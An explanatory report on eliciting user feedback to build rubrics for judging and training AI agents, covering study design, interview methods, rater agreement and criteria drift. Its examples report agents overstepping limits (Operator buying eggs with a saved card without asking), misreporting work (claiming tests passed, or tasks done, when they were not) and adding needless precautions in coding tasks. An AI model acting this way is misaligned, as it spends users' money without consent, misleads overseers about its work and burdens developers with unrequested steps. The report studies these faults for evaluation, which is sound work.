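# Building rubrics from what users say: eliciting natural-language criteria for judging and training AI agents

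## What a user-derived rubric is and when one is needed

A rubric is a set of written criteria for judging a piece of work, with descriptions of what earns each score. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and AI developers now use them to judge language models and agents. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as browsing, editing files or sending messages, to carry out a task. A user-derived rubric takes its criteria from people who watched or used the agent and said in their own words what they liked and disliked. Researchers sort those remarks, turn them into criteria and score new runs against the criteria, often using a language model to do the scoring.

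Such criteria matter when an agent finishes a task and the user is still unhappy. In early 2025 a Washington Post journalist, whose account the NZ Herald reprinted, asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator found a dozen on the grocery site Instacart and bought them with a card the journalist had saved there. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the bill to about $31. Operator did not clearly succeed at finding the cheapest eggs, since another site had listed eggs at $5.99, though with a $20 minimum order. But the larger complaint, which would apply even if it had found the cheapest eggs, is that Operator spent money without checking first when the journalist had only asked it to find eggs.

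### Whether the task was done, and how

A measure of task success compares the result with the request, for example by checking whether the order exists, the tests pass or the email went out. Manner of working covers everything else that a user may care about. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) calls evaluation of the first goal-oriented evaluation and of the second behaviour evaluation, and notes that this distinction is not the same as the one between outcome and process. For instance, a misleading final message comes at the end of a run but is still a fault of manner.

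The best evidence that people care how an agent works, even when its result is correct, comes from programming. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied needless precautions by coding agents, such as backing up files that anyone could regenerate or running tests that the project's own systems would run anyway. Twenty experienced developers blindly rated 800 runs that had all passed the task check, half of which included needless precautions. Satisfaction averaged 2.58 out of 5 for the runs with needless precautions and 3.85 for the others. Developers would have accepted the work as it stood in 38% of the runs with needless precautions and 78% of the others. The rating scale asked about maintainability, runtime and corrections needed, so part of the penalty was probably for superfluous code left behind rather than for the agent's conduct. Either way, the task check was a poor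 guide to this penalty, since 92.7% of the runs with a needless precaution across the whole experiment passed it.

The evidence for browsing agents is weaker because the users were simulated. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 people, who put 74 tasks in their own words to agents built on nine models. The agent met every requirement in 646 runs, of which the simulated user rated 62.7% 5 out of 5 and 25.9% 3 or lower. In another 800 runs, the agent failed a task that called for an action, such as sending an offer. The simulated user believed on delivery that 56% of these tasks were done, and still believed this of 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. Some of those agents had rightly stopped at a draft because the user wanted one, and others had misreported what they did. Li and colleagues warn that simulated ratings cannot replace feedback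 from real users, but their result suggests that real users who see only the agent's closing message may also praise work that was never done.

Logs of real work are loosely consistent with this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to have their coding agents logged. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, yet users interrupted or pushed back in about half of all turns. Much of that pushback was about plain failures, and the programmers were early adopters, so the figure does not directly measure poor conduct by the agents. Specific complaints are more informative. *AgentLens* (2026) includes a summary of 32 reviews of coding runs, of which 16 reported false or poorly supported claims about the state of the work, such as saying tests passed when the output showed failures,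 and 8 described internal reasoning or raw tool output appearing in messages to the user.

A program can check a shop's database to see whether an order exists, but not whether the agent should have asked the customer before placing it. One customer may want to approve every charge, while another may have handed over the card to avoid being asked. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) gives a similar example in which two simulated students reach the correct sum, but one had wanted hints first and was given the full setup of the problem instead. Someone has to state which behaviour counts as good. Developers can sometimes do this alone. OpenAI, for example, already had a rule that Operator should seek confirmation before a purchase, though Operator broke it. Asking users is worthwhile when developers do not know which behaviours matter to the people the agent serves, or how much they matter. A user study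 adds little when a program can check everything that anyone cares about, or when law or company policy already determines the right conduct.

### The parts of a rubric

Building a user-derived rubric starts with a formative study, a small, mostly qualitative study that researchers run before they settle the design of a system or measure, to learn what it should do or measure. Participants use the agent or look through trajectories, which are full records of what an agent saw, did and said during one task. From the participants' remarks, the researchers name attributes, which are dimensions of behaviour that users care about (some papers call them metrics or dimensions). Under each attribute they write one or more criteria, which are statements that a judge can mark as met, partly met or not met. An anchor describes the behaviour that earns a given score on a criterion. The rubric consists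 of the criteria, their anchors, their weights and a rule for combining the scores. A model judge is a language model that receives the rubric and a trajectory and returns scores.

Here is a small rubric for a shopping agent, invented for illustration.

| Attribute | Criterion | Met (1) | Partly met (0.5) | Not met (0) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before spending | The user approves the item and the full price before the agent orders | Agent states both and waits for a yes | Agent asks but leaves out the item or some fees | Agent orders without asking | 3 |
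| Truthful reporting | The final message matches what the agent did | Message gives every purchase and the amount charged | Message gives the purchase but a wrong amount | Message omits or invents a purchase | 2 |
| Showing the options | The user learns what the agent compared | Agent gives the full price of each option | Agent gives some options, or prices without fees | Agent gives only its own choice | 1 |

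The overall score is the weighted average of the marks. Operator bought the eggs without asking, which earns 0 on the first criterion. It reported the purchase but put the total at $19.68, which earns 0.5 on the second. It had mentioned the other site's price and minimum order, but not the full cost of each option, so it also earns 0.5 on the third. The score is therefore (3 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.25. Anyone who disagrees with this score can point to the mark, anchor or weight they would change.

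### Preferences, questionnaires and principles

Among the alternatives to rubrics for recording what people want, the most common in language model training is the pairwise preference, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. These preferences are used in reinforcement learning, where a model makes an attempt, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted to make high-reward attempts more likely. A second model learns from many human choices to predict which output people would pick, and its prediction serves as the reward. Rubric scores can also serve as the reward. Choosing is quick, and a choice can reflect a reaction that the person could not put into words, but it does not record the reason. If someone prefers one egg-buying run to another, the record does not show whether the price or the missing question decided it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement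 Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) makes the same criticism of the reward, which is a single opaque number. Pairwise preferences are also harder to collect for agents, because comparing two trajectories of a hundred steps each takes far more work than comparing two paragraphs.

A fixed questionnaire asks every user the same questions, so researchers can compare results across people, systems and years. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) used one with three items, on the detail, practical utility and diversity of the help received, each scored from 0 to 2. But researchers have to choose the items before hearing from any users, and this questionnaire had no item where a user could report that an agent had spent money without permission.

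General principles are the opposite extreme from individual reactions. A developer writes a short list of principles, often called a constitution, with entries such as helpfulness and honesty, and applies it to every task. The list covers situations that nobody studied, and outsiders can read and dispute it. But it leaves the particulars open, so helpfulness could support either buying the eggs or stopping to ask. Shan and Shao describe principles and rubrics as the same thing at different levels of specificity. In their notation, a constitution is a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), fixed before anyone has seen a task, and a rubric for one request x comes from the conditional distribution P(R|x). A user-derived rubric usually falls between the two in specificity because it covers a kind of task, such as online shopping.

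Compared with these methods, a user-derived rubric keeps the reasons and details users give, but it takes more work to make. It will also miss any behaviour that no participant encountered or thought to mention, whereas preference data might have reflected that behaviour indirectly and a broad principle might have covered it.

### Earlier rubrics and rating scales

The term "rubric" comes from educational assessment, as does the distinction between analytic and holistic rubrics. An analytic rubric scores each criterion separately, while a holistic rubric gives a single overall judgement, which is faster to apply but less informative (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*). The rubrics in this report are analytic.

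The closer ancestor comes from personnel psychology. In 1963 Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed what psychologists now call behaviourally anchored rating scales. Supervisors had been rating staff on scales labelled only from poor to excellent, and each could read those words differently. Smith and Kendall tied points on the scale to examples of behaviour, taken from incidents that practitioners had described. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) applied the method to engineers and used factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding which ratings move together, to split a broad notion of performance into separate components.

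These scales use practitioners' accounts to determine what gets rated, and they put written examples, called anchors, beside the scores. The two ideas may not be equally useful. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) tested them separately by comparing anchored scales with the same dimensions without anchors, and with dimensions that the researchers had chosen in advance. A later review of the format concluded that its strength may lie mainly in the dimensions it gathers, and less in the anchors, which would favour putting the effort into the formative study. However, the raters in that literature were people judging colleagues, and a model judge may rely more heavily on the anchors than a supervisor who has known the job for years.

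### Reliability, validity and kappa

In measurement theory, a good instrument is both reliable and valid. Reliability is how far repeated or independent scoring gives the same result, and validity is how far the scores reflect what they are meant to measure. An instrument can be reliable without being valid. For example, two judges who score an agent's honesty by counting the words in its final message will agree perfectly but learn nothing about it. Aich and colleagues found a subtler case, in which 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts gave more weight to requirements that a panel had judged less essential. The panel consisted of language models playing experts, so the finding shows a disagreement about importance but doesn't establish who was right.

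The usual first step in checking reliability is to have two raters mark the same trajectories. For example, they might each mark the same 50 for whether the agent asked before spending.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| **Rater A: no** | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| **Total** | 35 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 30 + 8 = 38 trajectories, or 76%. That sounds respectable, but both raters say yes most of the time, and two people who did so at random would often coincide. Rater A says yes in 74% of cases and rater B in 70%, so by chance both would say yes in 0.74 × 0.70 = 51.8% of cases and both no in 0.26 × 0.30 = 7.8%, which makes 59.6% in all. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters actually filled:

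kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.76 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These raters got about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so a researcher would want to find out what they read differently in the 12 disputed cases. Luo and colleagues report 96.5% agreement between their model judge and human labels, with a kappa of 0.93. The two figures are close because chance agreement was only about 50%, as the formula implies.

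### Rubric scoring in current use

Rubric scoring is now a standard product feature for developers. In *Rubric evaluators (preview)*, a documentation page for its Foundry platform, Microsoft advises developers to make rubric scores their primary measure of agent quality, although it does not yet recommend the preview for production work. A model judge scores the agent from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The service then takes the weighted average, rescales it to a maximum of 1.0 and, by default, passes scores of 0.5 or higher. The page's example is a restaurant-booking agent judged on six criteria, including recognising what the user wants (weight 9) and enforcing house rules such as a maximum party of eight (weight 5). An agent that books a table for twelve scores 0.35 and fails.

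It fails because the judge also marked it down on the other five criteria. With the lowest mark for house rules and full marks elsewhere, the same weights would give 135/155, or 0.87, so a booking that the restaurant cannot honour would pass comfortably. The example also has no anchors, so the judge must decide what separates a 3 from a 4.

Laboratories also score how agents work when developing their own. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes a rubric for selecting training data that covers both which requirements the agent fulfilled and how it performed the work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) scores coding agents on six categories of unwanted behaviour, each with six to nine items marked from 0 to 4, for use when no user reaction is available. Microsoft's service drafts its criteria from the agent's instructions or description,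 or from reference documents, and can also use records of past runs. Its list of inputs does not include what users said about the agent.

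## Designing the study: whom to ask, what to show them and how to ask

What people say about an agent depends on who they are, how much of its work they have seen and how the researcher asks. Researchers settle all three before collecting any feedback. Mistakes are hard to notice afterwards, because a behaviour that no participant saw or cared about will not appear in the notes.

### Whom to ask

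End users are the obvious choice, since they give the agent its tasks and are affected by the results. Domain experts, such as dietitians for an agent that plans meals, can recognise advice that sounds sensible but is wrong. Developers know which behaviours they could change, though they may overlook what confuses a newcomer. Bystanders don't use the agent but still feel its effects. For example, a colleague who keeps getting meeting requests from someone else's agent may dislike behaviour that its user finds convenient. None of the studies in this section recruited bystanders, so it is unclear how much they would add.

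*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that experts, lay users and language models write for the same requests. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers, and the ten lay users had previously had professional help with their diet or with learning maths. Each person worked on three requests in one field, such as giving dietary advice for Crohn's disease or a hint to a student stuck on an equation. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then about fifteen minutes revising and adding to them after reading three answers from different models. Five language models went through the same two stages with minimal instructions.

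The experts wrote professional standards into their criteria. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user given the same request wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. Lay users also wrote more than experts about cost, plain language and layout. The models mostly restated the request, for instance by requiring advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian thought potentially harmful. She added a criterion to exclude them, but the model writing criteria did not flag them.

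The table shows the average number of criteria on four topics in nutrition, before and after the writers saw any answers.

| Topic | Experts, before / after | Lay users, before / after | Models, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Understandable wording | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |
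| Visual formatting | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |

Before reading any answers, only the dietitians thought the system should ask the user questions, the topic here closest to how an agent behaves. In maths, however, lay users asked for this almost as often as the teachers did. After reading some answers, the dietitians wrote more criteria about understandable wording than the lay users did, so the usual summary that experts care about content and lay users about presentation is too simple.

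Szymanski and colleagues recommend involving experts, lay users and language models at different stages. Experts write criteria from the task alone, before any output can influence them. If the budget allows, they return later to mark errors and omissions in outputs, working slowly rather than giving quick ratings. Lay users contribute criteria while reviewing outputs, which they can do during usability tests the team already plans to run. Language models draft basic checks from the request and help people reword vague criteria. They do not write criteria from outputs, because they tend to treat whatever an output contains as a requirement.

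Nobody has yet tried this workflow in practice, and the study did not test whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable scores. The models dated from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so newer models with better instructions may write less generic criteria. The study also used written answers, not agent actions. If people are asked in advance what a shopping agent should do, they may think of prices and delivery times but not of how the agent uses a saved card. So for agents, the experts' second stage is probably more important than the workflow suggests.

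Within each group, the sample should cover the range of people rather than match their proportions in the population. Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, advises including some people with each important characteristic. For a shopping agent, that could mean newcomers and daily users, people on tight budgets, and people who tried the agent and gave it up. The wording of the invitation also affects who volunteers. For a study of friendship, Woolsey wrote a call for volunteers that would attract people with few or weak ties as well as those with many. An invitation to "share your love of AI shopping" would probably put off people who dislike it. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what stops people giving useful feedback to conversational agents, drew its findings from 11 experienced users, then interviewed 5 inexperienced ones to check whether the findings applied to them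 too.

### What to show them

Participants can use the agent live, look through recorded trajectories or respond to a description of something an agent might do. Live use gives the most natural reactions, especially when people bring their own tasks, money and data. But each participant then sees a different run, and a rare failure may never occur in a session. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) compromised by having participants chat with live agents while imagining themselves in a set scenario. Participants tried to give each agent the same amount of detail to keep the comparison fair.

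Recorded trajectories let everyone judge the same behaviour, and researchers can make sure that some contain failures, but the participants' own money is not at stake. Described scenarios can cover failures too rare or too harmful to stage. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, showed 73 experienced users concrete scenarios of agents failing and found that these helped them recall failures they had not mentioned unprompted. However, people reading a description can only predict how they would react, and the researcher has already chosen which failures they consider.

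If researchers choose recorded runs at random, participants may never see the behaviour that matters. If an agent makes an unapproved purchase in 5% of runs, someone who watches ten random runs has a 0.95^10 ≈ 60% chance of never seeing one. A better method is to sort the runs into groups and take some from each. Researchers can group runs by task, by agent, by whether the run passed the task check, and by whether it included a consequential step such as paying, deleting or messaging someone. Runs that passed the check in an odd way should form a separate group, because participants who saw only plain failures would mostly complain about the failure.

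The sample should keep a few random runs to catch problems that fall outside the groupings. Mittal and colleagues did this when they checked a program that labelled failures in Reddit posts. Their 95 posts included at least five examples of each of 23 kinds of failure, plus 25 posts chosen at random. It also helps to show participants two runs of the same task, one where the agent asked before paying and one where it did not, so that a difference in task can't explain their preference. The order of the runs should vary between participants so that the same run doesn't set everyone's expectations.

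People cannot see most of an agent's conduct from the finished result. When a box of eggs arrives, they cannot tell whether the agent read private emails to find the address or ignored a cheaper shop. This matters because participants in Mittal and colleagues' study rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. The simulated users described earlier also often believed an agent's closing message when the agent had not done the task. Researchers should show participants evidence of what changed, such as the order page or the card statement, alongside the agent's own account.

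A full transcript contains far more, but people misread it. *AgentGUI* (2026) asked eight people factual questions about agent runs, such as how the agent spent its time and which files it produced. They answered 80% correctly with a standard dashboard and 93% with a purpose-built viewer. Even people who know the work well can struggle to see what a step was for. In *Atlas* (2026), 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents almost daily said they had trouble telling how the outputs advanced their goals. Their written plans had left the agent to choose which hypotheses to prioritise.

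Participants reading a transcript also can't see what the user knew but never typed, and they get little sense of a twenty-minute wait. They easily overlook omissions, such as a question the agent should have asked. Researchers can reduce these problems by supplying the original request, the user's circumstances, the time of each step and the state of the site before and after the run. They can also begin with a couple of factual questions to check that participants understood the run, since those who didn't may complain about something the agent never did.

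### How to ask

**Critical incident technique.** John Flanagan developed this method during the Second World War to find out what made pilots effective. He asked combat veterans for incidents that had significantly helped or harmed their mission. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) set out the method for general use. Woolsey explains that researchers using it prefer factual reports of behaviour to general opinions and count only behaviour that made a real difference to the outcome.

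The researcher first states the aim of the activity in everyday words, because participants will use that statement to decide which incidents to report. Woolsey found "social support" too vague as the aim of friendship and asked instead about events that had strengthened or deepened the bond. For a shopping agent, the aim might be that the user can leave the shopping to it. The researcher then decides whose experience counts, how recent an incident must be and what would show that it mattered. The researcher might ask, "Think of a recent time when the agent did something that made you more willing, or less willing, to leave the shopping to it. What led up to that, what exactly did it do, and what happened afterwards?" The researcher follows up on the effect, for example by asking whether the user began checking every order, and then asks for more incidents, including one with the opposite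 effect.

A critical incident study needs systematic criteria for situations, behaviour and consequences, as well as a recent example. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of 11 teams in a software organisation, asked for a recent concrete task but did not claim to have used the full technique, because its records showed no such criteria. Details about an incident also help in judging whether the memory of it is accurate. Flanagan treated full and precise reports as accurate and suspected errors in vague ones. But even detailed reports leave out incidents that the user never noticed.

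In a **think-aloud** session, participants say what is going through their minds as they use or watch the agent. They first practise on an unrelated task. The researcher then starts the run and says, "Please tell me whatever you are thinking as you watch the agent work." If they fall silent, the researcher asks only what they are thinking now, because a question like "Was that purchase all right?" would influence what they notice. Recording the session lets the researcher match each remark to the step that prompted it. Agents often act faster than people can talk, so it helps if participants can pause a recorded run. Thinking aloud reveals small irritations that participants would not later recall as incidents, but people often react without giving a reason.

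**Repertory grid.** The psychologist George Kelly introduced this method in 1955 to learn which distinctions a person uses to make sense of other people. To apply it to agents, the researcher shows a user three runs of the same task and asks, "In what way are two of these alike, and different from the third?" The user might answer that two of the agents gave the price before paying. The researcher then asks what the opposite would be, which turns the answer into a scale with two ends, and the user rates all the runs on it. They repeat this with new sets of three until the user runs out of new distinctions. The result might look like this invented grid.

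| Distinction in the user's words | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells me the price before paying (1) or afterwards (5) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves me in charge (1) or takes over (5) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Looks at several shops (1) or only one (5) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The first two rows are identical, so for this user being in charge may simply mean hearing the price first. The researcher can ask the user whether that is right. The method is useful because the user supplies the distinctions, but the user has to keep three runs in mind, so short clips or summaries work better than full transcripts.

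**Laddering**, which grew out of Kelly's work, moves from a feature to the reason it matters. If a user liked seeing the delivery fee, the researcher asks, "Why is it important to you that the agent showed the fee?" The user may say that it gives the real cost. Asked why that matters, they may say that they have a weekly budget. Another user who liked the same feature may say that hidden fees feel dishonest. A criterion that the agent stays within the stated budget would serve the first user, but the second needs one about disclosure. The researcher can also go down the ladder by asking what the agent would have to do to respect the budget, which produces behaviour that a judge can look for. People asked "why" too many times may start inventing reasons, so the researcher should stop when the answers become circular or grand.

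These methods combine well. A session could begin with a critical incident from memory, move to thinking aloud over a recorded run, and finish with a comparison and a few ladders. Broad questions that don't name a behaviour to approve or condemn can catch what the methods missed. For example, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) asked people after a session whether anything had surprised them and whether they had at any point been unsure what to do next.

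### When people cannot say what they want

Researchers who built tools for steering and evaluating language models repeatedly found that people could recognise a poor output but couldn't explain why it was poor. The early studies concerned chatbots and written text rather than agents, and are now mainly of historical interest, but they tested several ways of helping people explain what was wrong.

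Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023), in *ConstitutionMaker*, watched eight designers and software engineers at a large technology company write principles for a chatbot of their choice. A principle was a standing rule, for example that the chatbot should introduce itself at the start of the conversation. They had 25 minutes and an early version of the tool. Many of the chatbot's replies seemed passable, so participants struggled to imagine better ones. When they did have a complaint, they found it hard to put into words and then to turn into a rule. They also wanted to test whether each rule worked.

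The finished tool therefore showed three candidate replies at every turn, and users could praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. When users praised or criticised a reply, the tool suggested reasons and turned the one they chose or wrote into a principle. Users could also rewind the conversation to test the principle. In a test with 14 people, participants wrote an average of 6.78 principles per chatbot with this version and 4.42 with one that showed a single reply and offered no help. With a single reply they mostly wrote rules against bad behaviour, whereas with three they often praised the reply they liked best. The test changed several features at once, so it does not show how much the extra replies contributed. Still, the change in what people wrote about is a good reason to show alternatives when researchers need to learn what users like as well as what annoys them.

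In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) studied eight practitioners with experience evaluating models. Each thought aloud while using a prototype, EvaluLLM, to set up a model judge that would find the best model for writing news headlines. Participants had to write their criteria in an empty box. One struggled because he had to do this before seeing any headlines, and another said it was hard even to work out for themselves what makes a title good. Participants tended to start with accuracy and consider style later, and many wanted templates they could adapt. Pan and colleagues recommended that tools let users develop their criteria interactively.

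The advice that experts should write criteria before seeing outputs suits dietitians, who have professional standards to draw on. There are no equivalent standards for a good headline or a considerate shopping agent, so people may need to see examples first. A study can collect criteria both before and after people see outputs, as long as it records the two sets separately, because people's criteria change as they judge examples.

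For *MetricMate* (2025), Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people 50 randomly selected patient messages to a hospital intake chatbot, with its replies. Participants acted as the chatbot's engineer and had 20 minutes to write criteria while thinking aloud. They could pick out bad replies but could not always say what was wrong with them. One paused over a reply containing the words "it sucks" and could say only that replies should not be like that. The tool that followed lets users sort examples into groups, then suggests criteria that might explain each group and shows examples that pass and fail each criterion. The participants, four software engineers and two doctoral students in computing, were suitable people to ask about the design of an evaluation tool, but a rubric for the chatbot itself would need to come from patients and hospital staff.

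### How many people to ask

Qualitative researchers usually aim for saturation, the point at which new interviews add little or no useful information. In *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) offer a way to check for it during a study. The researcher counts the distinct themes in a base of, say, the first four interviews, then counts the new themes in a run of the next two and divides that number by the base count. The researcher repeats this, moving the run forward one interview at a time, until the result falls to a chosen threshold, such as 5%.

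| Interview | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New themes | 17 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The base contains 17 + 8 + 5 + 7 = 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 add 7 more, or 19% of the base, and interviews 6 and 7 add 4, or 11%. Interviews 7 and 8 add only 1, or 3%, so the researcher can stop. The study reaches saturation at interview 6, and the next two interviews confirm it.

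Stopping at this point can leave themes out. Guest and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly resampling three real sets of interviews. In the two sets with more similar participants, the 5% threshold was typically reached after 6 to 8 interviews, which had produced about 80% of the themes in the full set. In the third, which covered women in Kenya and South Africa, it took 8 to 12 interviews, which had produced only 62% to 71% of the themes. Requiring no new themes raised the typical number to between 11 and 16 interviews across the three sets, but still missed some themes.

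The right number of participants therefore depends on the study. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* found that loosely structured interviews and participants who know less about the subject may call for a larger sample. Some researchers consider saturation too vague a standard. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes an alternative called information power, under which a study needs fewer people if it has a narrow aim, a specific group of participants and rich conversations. A study of how one shop's regular customers feel about an agent spending their money could then need fewer people than a study of what people in general want from agents.

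Critical incident studies measure sample size in incidents rather than people. Flanagan thought a study might need from 100 to several thousand incidents. According to Woolsey, researchers can stop collecting them when another 100 add only two or three new behaviours. This rule is demanding for a small team, but it guards against treating one short story from each of ten people as a thorough study.

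A small study can discover concerns that many people share. If a proportion p of users would mention a concern, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen participants mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With six participants, that chance is over 99% for a concern that 55% of users would mention, but only 47% for one that 10% would mention. With twelve participants, the chance for the less common concern is 72%. Hearing a concern from two people gives more confidence that it isn't peculiar to one person, but requires a larger sample. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation that a study needs 29 participants for an 80% chance of hearing a concern at least twice if 10% of users would mention it.

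The same study provides little evidence of how common a concern is. If three of ten participants object to unapproved spending, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who would object runs from about 7% to 65%, and that assumes a random sample, which formative studies rarely have. The other seven may also object but have talked about something else. Collecting many more remarks does not solve this. Mittal and colleagues found failure reports in 4,367 of 163,487 Reddit posts, but they did not treat this as a failure rate, because people choose what to post and are more likely to write about striking events. They used the posts to find kinds of failure and then asked their 73 participants about each kind directly. Rubric writers can similarly use interviews to find the attributes, then a larger survey if the weights are to depend on how many users care about each one.

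### Faults that show up in the remarks

A question such as "Did it bother you that the agent paid without asking?" suggests an attribute to participants that they may never have thought of. When this happens, several people use the interviewer's words in the transcript, but only just after the interviewer has used them. Keeping each question next to its answer makes this pattern visible and lets researchers mark which remarks were unprompted. To avoid leading participants, the interviewers in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) named no AI tools themselves and asked about a specific tool only after the instructor had mentioned it.

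Suggested answers can lead people as much as questions do. In the test of ConstitutionMaker, users picked a reason suggested by the tool for 37 of the 40 principles that came from praise. For the 28 that came from criticism, they picked a suggested reason for only 8 and wrote their own for the other 20. Participants said the suggestions helped them express what they already felt, which may well be true, but a rubric built from those 37 principles would still contain many reasons that a language model generated first.

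Praise is also more likely than criticism to be vague. A researcher can't learn from "It was really helpful" what the agent should do again. Such remarks are easy to recognize because they would fit any run and can't be connected to a step in the trajectory. The interviewer can ask which moment the person has in mind, or show another run and ask what was better about this one. If most of the praise remains vague while the complaints are specific, the rubric will be a list of prohibitions, which an agent could satisfy by doing very little.

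Some remarks are about the task or its surroundings, such as the price of eggs in a shop, rather than something the agent did, such as hiding the delivery fee. The two kinds are easiest to separate when several agents have done the same task, since a complaint about the task will turn up whichever agent did it. Mittal and colleagues agreed on rules for separating them before sorting their posts. They kept posts about how an agent handled its work, such as exceeding its instructions or falsely claiming to have finished. They left out service outages, general annoyance and cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. Developers who also want to measure ability would keep that last group but score it separately.

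Unrepresentative recruits are harder to detect, because their remarks can be specific, unprompted and entirely about the agent. The ConstitutionMaker and EvaluLLM studies recruited from large technology companies, and the MetricMate study recruited through referrals. Participants like these may never complain about technical language, because they understand it. They may also agree quickly, so early saturation can look like a sign of thorough work when it partly reflects how similar they are. A simple check is to interview three or four people from groups the study missed, such as older customers or people who gave up on the agent. If they raise several new themes, the earlier interviews covered only what the first group cared about.

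## Users' criteria shift as they judge, and differ between people

People often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reporting one they already had. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) takes this idea from a 1991 article by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. According to the paper, people in an unfamiliar situation form concrete preferences by thinking through how their general values apply to it. Someone who has never let an agent use their bank card may value thrift and control but have no view on whether the agent should stop to ask about a $3 delivery fee. They will form one during the interview, influenced by the run they happen to be watching.

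If users form their criteria as they judge, an interviewer can't simply collect them, because a user's remarks at the end of a session may contradict those at the start. People with similar values may also reach different criteria. The rubric writer then has to decide whose criteria to use and, when a user's criteria have changed, which version to keep.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, introduced the term criteria drift for the changes people make to their criteria while judging examples. They observed it in a study of EvalGen, a tool they built to help developers create automatic checks on a language model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as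 instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer gives outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best matches those grades.

Nine practitioners who had built language-model products tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They graded a model's answers for a set of 100 tweets. The model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each tweet and describe each entity in a sentence, without listing hashtags as entities.

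Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some answers kept the hashtag (#Nike) while others gave only the name (Nike), and wondered whether the plain name was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

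Grading outputs before choosing criteria helped, but people who did this still went on refining their criteria. Two participants graded between 5 and 10 outputs first, and one said this had revealed rules that were not in the prompt. One of the nine participants twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs, and they doubted that more time would help. Their participants had adjusted the criteria to suit the model's behaviour, so a new model or prompt could start the process again. The researchers compared this process to teachers revising a rubric as they mark, and to courts, where new cases keep testing the standard.

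There is good evidence that people revise their criteria while judging, at least for developers working on a task that someone else set. The suggestion that criteria may never settle is more speculative, because the sessions were short and only three participants went back for another round of revisions. Teachers' criteria, for example, seem to settle enough for them to finish marking.

### Learning what they want, or fitting the examples

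Criteria may also drift because people fit them too closely to the few outputs they have seen, much as a machine learning model can match its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Szymanski and colleagues, who also found that dietitians and teachers changed their criteria after reading answers, raised this possibility but did not settle it.

Either explanation could fit the change to the proper-noun criterion. Perhaps the two participants realised that a list with one odd entry is still useful, in which case the looser criterion is closer to what they want. Or perhaps they lowered their standards to what this model could manage, and would raise them again for a better one. Adding a criterion after seeing a new failure is less suspicious. A user who complains about an invented purchase would presumably object to it in any set of runs, and hadn't thought to mention it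 before. Agreement between participants doesn't show which explanation is right, because seeing the same outputs may be enough to shift everyone's criteria in the same direction.

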